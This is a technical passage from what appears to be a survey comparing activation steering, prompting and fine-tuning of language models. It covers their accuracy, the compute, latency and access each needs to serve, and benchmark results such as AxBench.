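They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks covering common sense, mathematics and nested list operations. Averaged across tasks, the adapters' accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with about 0.04% as many trainable parameters. Differences on some individual tasks were larger. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapters scored 2.0 points lower than full fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions and 1.9 points higher on a test of pronoun resolution.

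LoRA had roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as the adapters. It averaged 2.2 points below full fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B but 0.8 points above it on Qwen 3 4B. The adapters were 0.9 points below full fine-tuning on Qwen 3 4B, so they are not consistently better than LoRA. An even smaller version of the adapters, which learned one fixed vector per layer, was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model.

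Another test trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% of comparisons, the best adapter 11.3% and the better of two LoRA versions 10.5%. The standard errors were about half a point, so these differences are too small to rank the methods reliably.

Models with similar accuracy can compute different things. Adila and Cooper subtracted the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version. Adding these differences back to the original model's activations reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. When they used the best linear approximation of the differences instead, the output probabilities were often further from the fine-tuned model's than those of ReFT, an earlier method for training changes to activations. Linear adapters still performed well when trained directly on the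 tasks, so they may reach similar answers through a different computation.

The mathematical comparison applies only to small changes, so it is of little use at the high steering strengths that push activations far from their normal range. Adila and colleagues also note that their adapters combine a choice of where to intervene with intervening at every layer, so the results do not show how much each contributes. They tested a moderate number of tasks and did not study latency, memory use or side effects in any depth.

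### Training weights and activations together

Combining steering and fine-tuning might help if they can do different things. Suppose a layer receives $x$ and its MLP adds $F(x)$. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights can produce $x + aF(x)$, which leaves $x$ unchanged. Linear steering after the block can produce $b(x + F(x))$, which scales both terms together. Using both can produce $b(x + aF(x))$, so $b = 2$ and $a = 0.5$ give $2x + F(x)$, which neither could produce alone.

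The adapter and the LoRA update tend to learn the same thing early in training. Adila and colleagues prevent this by removing from the adapter's output every direction that the LoRA update can produce. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the adapter uses $(I - VV^\top)W_2$ in place of $W_2$.

The reported gain of up to 3.8 points matches the result on yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2-1B, where joint training scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. But rank-16 LoRA alone, with slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%. Across nine combinations of model and task, joint training beat rank-16 LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points. It tied once and lost three times, once by 5 points. The algebra shows that joint training can represent more functions, but these results give little reason to prefer it to a larger LoRA.

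### Turning a weight change into a steering vector

The translation also works in the other direction. *First-Order Steering* starts from LoRA updates for several behaviours, each multiplied by a strength $s_k$, and approximates their effect on a layer's activation by

$$h'(x,s) \approx h(x) + \sum_k s_k \frac{\partial h'}{\partial s_k}.$$

Each derivative is a direction in activation space. It depends on the prompt $x$, so the method averages it over many prompts to get one steering vector per behaviour. The error bound for the first approximation grows with the square of the strengths and with how sharply the layer's response curves. Averaging adds a second error, which is larger when the derivative varies more between prompts.

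In the experiments, three models had to use elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language, alone and in combination. Merged LoRA weights produced the requested behaviours 78.2% of the time. Steering vectors derived from the same kind of update did so 42.6% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Linear-AcT, the best of the other steering methods. Much of the gap between the LoRA weights and these vectors could arise because the LoRA updates acted at every layer and the vectors at only one.

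### Prompting as steering that varies by token

To treat prompting as steering, Heyman and Vandeputte run the model twice on a reply that it wrote after an instruction, once with the instruction in the input and once without. The prompt's effect on token $i$ is the difference between the two activations:

$$h_i^{\text{prompted}} = h_i + \Delta_i.$$

This equation is true of every prompt by definition, so the informative part is how $\Delta_i$ varies. If $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and length at every token, the instruction would be equivalent to a fixed steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the length of $\Delta_i$ varies widely. In the examples they examined from Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy had its strongest effects at sentence markers and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery. The effect also varied by layer, and in some layers the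 prompt contributed almost nothing beyond the first few tokens of the question.

Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations left them further from those a prompt produces than they were without steering. Later layers corrected part of this error, which may help explain why fixed vectors work even though they imitate prompts poorly.

PSR, which learns a strength for each token, came much closer to matching the activations that a prompt produces. When it was applied at every layer for sycophancy, the activations from layer 10 onwards were more similar to the prompted ones than the activations from a differently worded prompt for the same trait were. PSR was less successful with formatting instructions, where training barely reduced the error for several types. This suggests that one direction per layer cannot represent what those prompts do.

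### Steering only the first few tokens

A prompt acts from the start of the text, whereas steering usually continues for the whole reply. Zhu and Zhu asked whether steering could also stop early. They prove that, for a single attention head, changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token. If the existing token has attention weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, and the prompt token would have $a_p$ and $v_p$, it is enough to give the existing token

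$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

For instance, two tokens with weights 1 and 3 and values 2 and 6 can be replaced by one token with weight 4 and value 5. Its contribution is 4 × 5 = 20, the same as 1 × 2 + 3 × 6. Steering can set both the weight and the value if some change to the activation alters the token's attention weight but not its value.

The proof holds all other activations fixed. Attention weights also depend on the attending token, so a match that is exact for one later token may be only approximate for the next. Longer prompts and more steered tokens make the match harder to maintain, and measurements of attention in OLMo 3 7B showed the same tendency. Neither the proof nor the measurements establish that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model.

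Prefix steering adds an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next four tokens, then stops. Zhu and Zhu tested it on four models, on tasks covering safety, sentiment, politeness and the format of mathematical answers. It often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply and did less damage to accuracy on general tests. In one example, steering a single token made the model open with "Sorry" and go on to refuse a request for drug synthesis. The effect could also reappear much later, in the format of an answer that followed long reasoning.

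Zhu and Zhu leave open why the effect lasts. The change might survive in the model's internal state, or the first words might make the rest more likely, as "Sorry" does for a refusal. The first explanation depends on the KV cache, because an edit persists only if it affects keys or values that later steps read, as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Switching off a steering vector therefore restores the original model for the next request, but not necessarily for the rest of the current reply.

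### Two published classifications

Ostermann and colleagues compare methods by what they offer a user. They rate each on eight criteria, with + for a strength that the literature commonly demonstrates, − for a known limitation or cost, and 0 for mixed or insufficient evidence:

| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning, RLHF | Soft prompts | LoRA | Difference-based steering | Trained steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
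| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| Generalization | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 | 0 | + | 0 |
| Composability | + | − | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

Where a method intervenes is evidently a poor guide to most of the rated properties. Soft prompts change the input and LoRA changes the weights, yet they receive identical ratings. Full fine-tuning also changes the weights, but its ratings differ from LoRA's on five criteria.

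Steering is rated above every other method in the table on only one criterion, specificity, which means having little effect on unrelated behaviour. The evidence for difference-based steering includes measured losses of 2–4% on a test of general knowledge, but the support for trained steering is an argument that developers can choose layers and positions precisely, rather than a measurement of side effects. Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They also rate full fine-tuning low on reversibility, assuming that undoing it requires retraining, but a developer who kept the old weights can reload them.

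Huang reviews 116 works related to hallucination, in which a model makes false or unsupported statements. Huang sorts the methods by what they change: the evidence in the input, the scores of possible next tokens, internal states, claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer. Some methods mask attention heads solely to produce a weaker prediction, which they compare with the normal one to choose a token. Huang classes these as changing token scores, but masking the same heads during the model's ordinary run would count as changing internal states.

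A separate scale describes preparation. T0 methods use existing components as they are, T1 methods calculate statistics from examples, T2 methods train an auxiliary component, and T3 methods update the model itself. A difference of means is T1 and ITI, with its trained classifiers, is T2, even though both add a vector. Huang's scheme thus separates where a method acts from much of how its intervention is selected. However, it concentrates on T0 and T1 and gives fine-tuning little coverage, and its last two families don't fit naturally into a division between internal and external control.

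### Which comparisons the labels help

The distinction between internal and external control is useful when checking whether someone has found the right part of a model. If a provider claims that a direction represents formality, researchers can test the claim by adding random vectors of the same length as a control, which Huang recommends. They can also check whether the direction changes anything besides tone. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning don't involve a claim about a specific component, so researchers can judge the results only by what the model writes.

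The internal/external label is much less helpful for comparing how much work methods require. The work before deployment depends mainly on how the change is selected. For example, ReFT-r1 needs training examples, just as LoRA does. The work per request depends on where the change is made and whether the developer has merged it into the weights.

The distinction between internal and external control can also hide the reason for an experimental result. A test of CAA against full fine-tuning varies where the change is made, how it is chosen and how long it lasts, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. AxBench better isolates how the change is chosen when it compares several ways of finding a vector for the same layer. Adila and colleagues come closer to isolating where the change is made by training weights and activations on the same tasks. The internal and external labels would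 not distinguish those two methods, since training on examples determines the change in both.

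## What each approach costs in compute, latency and access

One argument for steering is that adding a vector takes almost no arithmetic or time, and a few hundred examples are enough to compute the vector, whereas an instruction lengthens every request and fine-tuning needs a training run. Goodfire, which was selling access to SAE features at the time, makes the strongest version of this claim in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024), calling feature steering "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning".

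The premise about arithmetic is correct. Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on the serving software, how much tuning the vector needs and whether the server caches the instruction. The argument also requires the developer to have access to the model's activations.

It helps to split the set-up cost in two. If general preparation costs $P$, each new behaviour costs $S$ to set up, and each request costs an extra $c$, then $B$ behaviours and $R$ requests cost

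$$P + BS + cR.$$

A hypernetwork has a large $P$ and a small $S$. A difference of means has no $P$ but incurs $S$ again for every behaviour. An instruction takes few resources to write, and nearly all the resources it uses are in $c$.

### Counting operations

A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ arithmetic operations to process a token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training needs about $6N$ per token, with $2N$ for the forward pass and $4N$ for the backward pass, which computes how the error depends on the activations ($2N$) and on the weights ($2N$). Both estimates leave out attention's comparisons between tokens, which require a lot of computation in long texts.

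Suppose the internet provider uses a model the size of Gemma-2-9B, with 9 billion parameters and activations of 3,584 numbers. Each token takes 18 billion operations. A steering vector at one layer adds 3,584 operations, or one for every five million the model already performs. Steering all 42 layers adds about 150,000 operations, which is still negligible.

A 200-token instruction takes 200 × 18 billion = 3.6 trillion operations per request if the server processes it afresh each time. Fine-tuning on, say, 1,200 example conversations of 300 tokens each (360,000 tokens) takes 6 × 9 billion × 360,000, or about 19,400 trillion operations. The instruction uses the same number over 5,400 requests, which a busy support line might receive in a day.

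Prompt caching greatly reduces the compute an instruction requires, because the server reuses the instruction's stored keys and values. Later tokens still have to attend to the instruction. With 42 layers and 16 attention heads of dimension 256, each later token needs about 4 × 42 × 16 × 256 = 690,000 operations to attend to one earlier token, or 138 million to attend to the instruction's 200 tokens. If the customer's question and the reply total 200 tokens, the cached instruction adds 28 billion operations per request, less than 1% of the uncached figure. With caching, fine-tuning would need about 710,000 requests to make up for the compute used in training.

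LoRA reduces the computation needed for training. The software still works backwards through the frozen weights but doesn't compute how to change them, so each token takes about $4N$ operations instead of $6N$. Training on the same data then takes 12,960 trillion operations. The memory savings are larger. Full fine-tuning with the usual Adam optimizer keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, including gradients and running averages. That is 144 GB here, too much for a single 80 GB GPU. With LoRA, the frozen weights need only 18 GB at two bytes each, and the added matrices need very little.

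Setting up the vector also takes compute. Computing a difference of means from 200 pairs of 300-token texts means running the model on 120,000 tokens, or 2,160 trillion operations. If the provider then tries 14 strengths at each of 10 layers, on 20 test requests of 200 tokens, the model processes another 560,000 tokens and the total rises to 12,240 trillion operations. This search takes far more compute than the vector itself and brings steering's total close to LoRA's.

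| Method | Set-up (trillions of operations) | Extra work per request (billions) | Requests to recover set-up, against an uncached instruction | Against a cached instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached instruction | 0 | 3,600 | – | – |
| Cached instruction | 3.6 | 28 | – | – |
| Vector, layer and strength known | 2,160 | 0.0007 | 600 | 78,000 |
| Vector, after the search | 12,240 | 0.0007 | 3,400 | 440,000 |
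| LoRA, merged | 12,960 | 0 | 3,600 | 470,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 19,440 | 0 | 5,400 | 710,000 |

Fine-tuning also often takes several attempts, each requiring another full run, but the amount of computation is still small. An A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the fine-tuning run would take less than three minutes of GPU time. Writing and checking 1,200 good examples would probably cost the provider much more than the GPU time. Preference training needs more computation because developers must also generate and compare answers.

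### How far a cached prompt is free

Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, uses a similar calculation to argue that researchers overstate how much computation steering saves. Wu estimates that an instruction of 50 to 400 tokens adds well under 1% to the computation for each new token once the whole context reaches a few thousand tokens. This estimate covers only decoding, so it assumes that the server has already processed the instruction. The formula also understates the computation for attention because it counts just one attention head per layer. Counting all the heads in the 9-billion-parameter model gives about 0.8% for 200 tokens, so Wu's conclusion still holds.

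Percentages can mislead here. The instruction's share of the compute shrinks in a long conversation because everything else takes more compute, but the instruction itself still adds the same amount per generated token.

The cached instruction takes up about 66 MiB of memory, compared with 7 KiB for the vector. The server can keep one copy for all customers, but ordinary attention software reads that copy separately for each request in a batch. For a batch of 32 requests, it reads about 2 GiB this way at every decoding step, in addition to the 18 GB of weights that the whole batch shares. More specialised software can combine these reads.

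For customers of a commercial model, the cost of an instruction also depends on how the company prices caching. When OpenAI introduced automatic caching in October 2024, it halved the price of cached input, but only for inputs longer than 1,024 tokens. A 200-token instruction would have qualified only as part of a longer shared prompt, and the discount was much smaller than the reduction in computation.

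### From operations to milliseconds

Jin and colleagues timed several steering methods on one A100, with a single request at a time and 128 generated tokens, and averaged ten runs. The times are in milliseconds:

| Method | Prefill, Gemma-2-2B | Each token, Gemma-2-2B | Prefill, Gemma-2-9B | Each token, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.0 | 34.1 | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Difference of means | 35.9 | 34.5 | 59.8 | 57.0 |
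| SAE feature | 36.5 | 34.0 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| HyperSteer | 124.1 | 34.8 | 182.3 | 57.9 |
| FLAS | 55.1 | 51.8 | 93.6 | 79.5 |

The fixed vectors made almost no difference to speed. HyperSteer took 3.2 to 3.5 times as long at prefill, because its hypernetwork has to run before the reply begins, and then generated tokens at nearly the normal speed. FLAS took about 1.6 times as long at prefill and 1.4 to 1.5 times as long for each token.

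The length of the reply determines which of these delays matters. On the 9-billion-parameter model, an unsteered reply of 128 tokens takes about 7.3 seconds. HyperSteer's prefill adds an eighth of a second, while FLAS adds nearly three seconds. For a one-word answer, HyperSteer would be slower.

FLAS also shows that the number of operations is a poor predictor of latency. In the larger version, its network has 255 million parameters and runs three times per token. This adds about 1.5 billion operations to the model's 18 billion, an increase of 8.5%, but the measured slowdown was 39%. Jin and colleagues had not optimised their code and expect to reduce the slowdown to 18–22%, but they have not yet demonstrated this.

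The baseline in these tests was slow. Each token took 57 ms, although an A100 needs only about 10 ms to read all the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. Most of the 57 ms must have gone on software overhead, which makes the time added by one vector addition hard to notice. The tests also didn't include a prompt. Processing an uncached 200-token instruction at 40% of the A100's peak speed would take around 29 ms, which few customers would notice before a seven-second reply.

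Steering becomes easier to notice when the software is fast. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, built steering into vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with an A6000 GPU. Their vectors contained only zeros, so steering couldn't change the length of the replies and the tests measured only the cost of applying it. Compared with plain vLLM, the number of tokens generated per second fell by these amounts:

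| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All 28 layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

Steering one layer should add less than a millionth to this model's arithmetic, but it lowered speed by 10.3% in batches of short replies. Steering 28 layers lowered it by only two percentage points more, so most of the slowdown evidently comes from having the steering software switched on at all. Xu and colleagues emphasise that EasySteer keeps 81–91% of vLLM's speed with three vectors, but that range is for batches, and it kept 66–77% for single requests.

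This overhead is probably a smaller share of running time on larger models, because their own computation takes longer. Feng and colleagues ran seven sets of tests on Gemma-2-9B with an H100, one request at a time. The unsteered model took 53 minutes. Their method, which changes at most 100 numbers, added 2.8% to that time, while ITI added 11.8%. On a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama, their method added about 3.5%. These delays are modest, but they are thousands of times larger than the extra arithmetic alone would account for.

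### Why a small addition can take so long

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and a CPU normally launches each one. Serving software avoids this by recording the series as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can then replay without waiting for the CPU. According to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), replaying a graph cut each decoding step of a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 by 3.05 ms, or 20.6%. On the slower L4, the gain was under 3%, because the GPU's work took up nearly all the time.

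The simplest way to steer a model is with a hook, a piece of Python code that interrupts the model at a chosen layer. Hooks don't run inside a CUDA graph, so a developer who turns graphs off to use hooks loses the time that graphs save at every step, even if steering only requires a small vector addition.

Clamping an SAE feature also adds computation because it requires running the encoder. With 16,384 features and activations of 3,584 numbers, the encoder needs about 117 million operations per token, or 0.65% of the 9-billion-parameter model's computation. With 131,072 features, it needs 5%.

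*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured SAE steering in diffusion language models, which revise a whole text over many steps. SAE steering added between 5% and 51% to the running time, while a contrastive vector added at most about 3%. The 51% increase came from a model that ran an SAE at four layers during each of 64 quick steps. In a vision-language model, *Dr. No* (2026) found that running time rose by only 1% and memory use by half a gibibyte.

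### Steering many customers in one batch

Servers process requests in batches so that they can read the weights once for the whole batch. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that this complicates steering because the server puts tokens from different requests in one array. Under continuous batching, it assembles a new batch for every run of the model, with some requests in prefill and others decoding. Adding a "formal" vector to the whole array would make every reply in the batch formal, even if only one request called for it.

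The software therefore has to track which rows belong to which request. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from a UK government code repository, reads vLLM's record of where each request begins and adds the vector only to the matching rows, so different requests in the same batch can use different vectors. In a test with a 30-billion-parameter model, it was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, but the test involved copying out activations for every token, which steering doesn't require.

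CUDA graphs also make steering difficult because they replay the same operations with fixed array sizes and memory addresses, so the server can't add an operation when a request needs steering. OrigaMI solves this by building all the available interventions into the graph beforehand and giving each request a set of switches. Blum and colleagues tested ten applications on four models and report negligible overhead, with switching up to 1,000 times faster than in other systems.

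Some methods also need attention scores, which the standard fast implementation of attention never writes to the GPU's main memory. OrigaMI includes a modified implementation that exports them. Most of the 20 methods that Blum and colleagues surveyed act after the MLP, where the values are readily available.

Goodfire presents a company with ten customer segments as a good case for steering, because the company could adjust features instead of maintaining ten prompts. But ten prompts are easy to serve, since they are ordinary inputs that any server can process in the same batch. Ten fully fine-tuned models would be much harder to serve, because each would need its own 18 GB of weights, and requests for different models couldn't share the work of reading the weights.

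LoRA avoids most of this problem. A rank-8 addition to all the attention matrices of the 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 18 MB. Serving software can keep one copy of the original model and apply a different addition to each request, which adds about 18 million operations per token, or 0.1%. A steering vector is far smaller, at 7 KiB, but the difference in size will rarely decide which method a company uses.

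### Setting up each new behaviour

Latency tables don't include work done before a request. Jin and colleagues point out that the prompting method in AxBench uses GPT-4o mini to write an instruction for each concept. This adds a charge for every concept and makes the method depend on a more capable model. The steering methods also need preparation. ReFT-r1 trains on responses written by GPT-4o mini, and the training takes about another 666 trillion operations per concept. AxBench needed instructions for hundreds of concepts, but a provider that only wants formal replies can write the instruction itself in a minute.

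*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what a steering method requires on first use. The method, A3S, rewrites a text in the style of a particular author. The model first produces 16 altered versions of the author's writing, changing features such as tone or narrative perspective. A3S then computes a vector from the differences.

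A3S took 28 to 33 seconds to build each author's vector, which used about 405,000 tokens on Reddit posts. It can then reuse the vector, and each rewrite takes about 900 tokens. Three prompting methods needed between 3,700 and 10,300 tokens for each complete rewrite. On these figures, A3S would match the total token use of the prompting method that used the most tokens after 43 rewrites, and of the one that used the fewest after about 146.

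This comparison favours A3S because it counts the analysis of the author's style every time for the prompting methods. They could instead save the resulting description and reuse it, as A3S reuses its vector. A simpler steering method in the same tests used only 217 tokens in total because it needed no newly generated examples, so the high token use of A3S comes from how it collects its data.

Choosing the steering strength can take more compute than finding the direction. A3S searches for a new strength for each input, which takes about six extra generations. Its reported search time was 11.7 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for a binary search. That delay may be acceptable for rewriting an essay, but not for a support chat.

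A developer can choose one steering strength in advance. Feng and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 for both the strength and the number of dimensions to steer. The best strengths ranged from 8 to 100 across their tasks and models, so a good setting for one task may fail on another. A quick search with 100 examples took about five minutes on an H100 for one task. On Llama 2, the quick search achieved most of the full search's gain, with an average accuracy of 61.03%, compared with 61.34% after the full search and 56.01% without steering.

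Collecting the activations is quick by comparison. Feng and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes for 6,700 pairs of examples covering all seven tasks, or about two minutes per task. This is similar to the estimated GPU time for the small fine-tuning run above.

### Training an SAE or a steering network

Training an SAE takes much more compute. If the training set contains 4 billion tokens, running the whole 9-billion-parameter model to collect the activations takes 72 million trillion operations, equivalent to 3,700 of the fine-tuning runs in the example. Running the model only up to the layer of interest reduces this figure, but training the SAE itself requires further computation. Developers can avoid this computation by using a published SAE, but Feng and colleagues note that these exist for only a few model families, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

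FLAS also requires a long training run before it can be used. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 80,000 steps, with 32 examples per step and at most 256 tokens per example. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the forward runs alone could take as much compute as about 600 of the small fine-tuning runs, though early stopping and shorter examples would reduce this. The training might be worthwhile for a company that needs thousands of different behaviours, but it would not be for the internet provider, which wants one tone.

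### Retrieved documents and longer outputs

If the provider adds 1,000 tokens of retrieved documents to a request, the model needs another 18 trillion operations, five times as many as for the uncached instruction. At 40% of an A100's peak speed, this delays the reply by about 144 ms, on top of the time for the search. The keys and values for these tokens take up 328 MiB of memory until the reply is complete. Caching can rarely avoid the extra computation. Editing a fact into the weights avoids the added computation, delay and memory use on each request, although each edit takes time to compute.

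Output tokens can cost even more. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose using the cheapest method that shifts a model's expressed values far enough, trying prompts first, then chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and finally training. They tested two models on ten values each. Prompts were enough in 13 of the 20 cases, reasoning was enough in two more, and the other five needed some form of training.

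Trying prompts first makes sense, but reasoning can end up using more compute than training. If it adds 500 tokens to each reply, it uses 9 trillion operations per request. After about 2,200 such requests, it would have used as much compute as the fine-tuning run in the example.

Steering can also save compute by shortening replies. Xu and colleagues report that a vector against overthinking cut the number of tokens a reasoning model produced by 40%. On a 2,000-token reply, this would save far more compute than applying the vector uses. A steering method that makes replies longer would increase compute use, but this increase wouldn't show up in speed tests with zero-valued vectors.

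### Access to the activations

Steering requires access to a model's activations while it runs, so it is usually unavailable to customers of closed models. Most commercial interfaces accept text and return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Customers can write prompts and add retrieved documents. Some companies have also sold fine-tuning, which lets customers upload examples without seeing the weights.

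The companies themselves do work with activations. Blum and colleagues cite probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini, and similar classifiers that Anthropic has tested on real traffic. These probes read activations without changing them, but they show that it is practical for a large commercial service to use a model's internal state.

A third party can also withdraw the access it sells. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the API and demo for its feature steering. A company that depended on them would have had to rebuild its controls elsewhere.

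The remaining option is to run a model with downloadable weights. The operator has to pay for GPUs even when no customers are using the model, so this option is a poor fit for a pilot with fifty users. A 9-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, but the largest open models need a cluster. vLLM-Lens works with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, but its tests on that model used 16 H100s.

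Even on a company's own server, reading or changing a model's activations requires extra software. Ko, Fang and colleagues wrote in *vLLM Hook v1* (November 2026) that standard vLLM still doesn't let developers do either. Their plug-in adds this access and lets each request specify its own steering vector, layers and strength. By default, it records the steering operation in the CUDA graph, which avoids the delay that ordinary hooks cause. Ko and colleagues report a small overhead without giving a figure, and advise developers to intervene in as few places as possible.

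The available tools also differ in which steering methods they support well. vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream, so it would need new code for ITI, which steers individual attention heads. Blum and colleagues found that EasySteer's optimised mode covers only some steering methods, and that EasySteer runs much more slowly with the others.

Each time the company changes models, internal methods require access to the new model's weights or activations. A steering vector is specific to one model's activations, and LoRA additions are specific to the weights they were trained with. Jin and colleagues also had to train a separate FLAS network for each model they used. The internet provider could instead give a new model the same written instruction on the first day and check whether the replies were still formal.

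## How well steering, prompting and fine-tuning reach the same target

A provider that checks whether a new model's replies are still formal is testing efficacy, which is how far an intervention produces the intended change. The provider also needs to check the quality of the replies, because a model that only repeats "Dear Sir or Madam" is formal but useless. Researchers who compare steering, prompting and fine-tuning therefore score the quality of each reply as well, usually by asking another language model to judge it.

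### How the scoring works

In AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, the judge gives each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score $C$ rates how well the reply brings in the target concept, the instruction score $I$ how closely it relates to the user's request, and the fluency score $F$ how natural the writing is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

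which also runs from 0 to 2. As any one score shrinks towards zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and pulls the overall score to zero, however good the other two are.

In an example from Jin and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B had to explain how to look after a wooden table while bringing in numbers and their formatting. When prompted to do this, the model gave sensible advice and a strained comparison to "a number's precise digits". The judge gave the reply 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which have an ordinary average of 1 but a harmonic mean of 0. With FLAS, the reply contained numbered steps, time intervals and a humidity range. It scored 2, 2 and 1, for a harmonic mean of 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

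A reply with no zeros on the three criteria scores at least 1 overall. Prompting averaged 0.73 on this model, so at least 27% of its replies must have received a zero on one or more criteria.

### AxBench's results in early 2025

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features and tried to bring each one into replies from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Both models were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them further to follow requests. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on five ordinary requests and tested it on five others. These are the average scores, with steering at layer 20:

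| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Classifier direction | 0.091 | 0.108 |

To save compute, Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model.

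The prompting baseline was competent but far from optimised, because nobody revised the instructions after seeing the replies, as a provider normally would. GPT-4o-mini wrote these instructions, which sometimes included an example of how to work the concept into an unrelated answer. The success of prompting also depended heavily on the model. It improved by almost half between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, while LoRA did slightly worse on the larger one.

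The gap between fine-tuning and steering depends partly on which methods are counted as fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues include LoReFT, which trains a low-rank change to activations and does not change the model's weights. ReFT-r1 also came close to fine-tuning in one setting, scoring 0.633 at layer 10 of the smaller model, against 0.637 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Training on example responses seems to have helped more than changing weights did, but a plain vector trained on the same examples, without ReFT-r1's detection scores, did worst of all.

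Increasing the strength of the weaker methods didn't make them competitive, because it lowered the instruction score for all of them. At the earlier layers, the concept score eventually fell too.

*Steering LLMs?* attributes much of the SAEs' poor performance to bad feature descriptions. Its method matches SAE features to tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and tunes the strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAEs then scored about as well on Gemma-2-9B as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. But the SAEs had an easier test, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, where prompting also did worse than on these simple tags. The method also selects features that already match a tag well, whereas a provider that wants formality may find no suitable feature in the SAE.

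### Steering methods that passed the prompting baseline

HyperSteer and FLAS steer from a written description, so researchers can also test them on concepts that were not in their training data. The table compares their scores with prompting's on seen and unseen concepts, using new requests in both cases.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, seen | Gemma-2-2B, unseen | Gemma-2-9B, seen | Gemma-2-9B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
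| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

HyperSteer did slightly better than prompting on concepts it was trained on, but much worse on new ones. FLAS beat prompting in all four comparisons, by a wide margin on the smaller model.

With the larger model, FLAS led prompting by only 0.022 on unseen concepts. Jin and colleagues estimated on the smaller model that choosing a different 100 test concepts could move the average by 0.038 in either direction, so this lead could easily be chance. They also took the prompting scores from earlier papers that used a different, unpublished list of unseen concepts. FLAS's replies could run to 256 tokens, compared with 128 in AxBench, which gave it more room to bring in a concept.

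The evidence for FLAS is strongest on a small model that follows instructions poorly. FLAS also needed a lot of training data to beat prompting, scoring below it when trained on about 1,900 concepts and above it when trained on about 5,500. On the newer Qwen3-4B, FLAS reached 0.960, but Jin and colleagues compared this with the prompting score for Gemma-2-2B. Without a prompting test on Qwen3-4B, it is unclear which method works better on that model.

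### Adding a concept and removing one

AxBench tests only whether a method can add a concept. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a method can remove one. It uses SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each in an instruction-tuned version and a base version, which has had only the original training to predict text.

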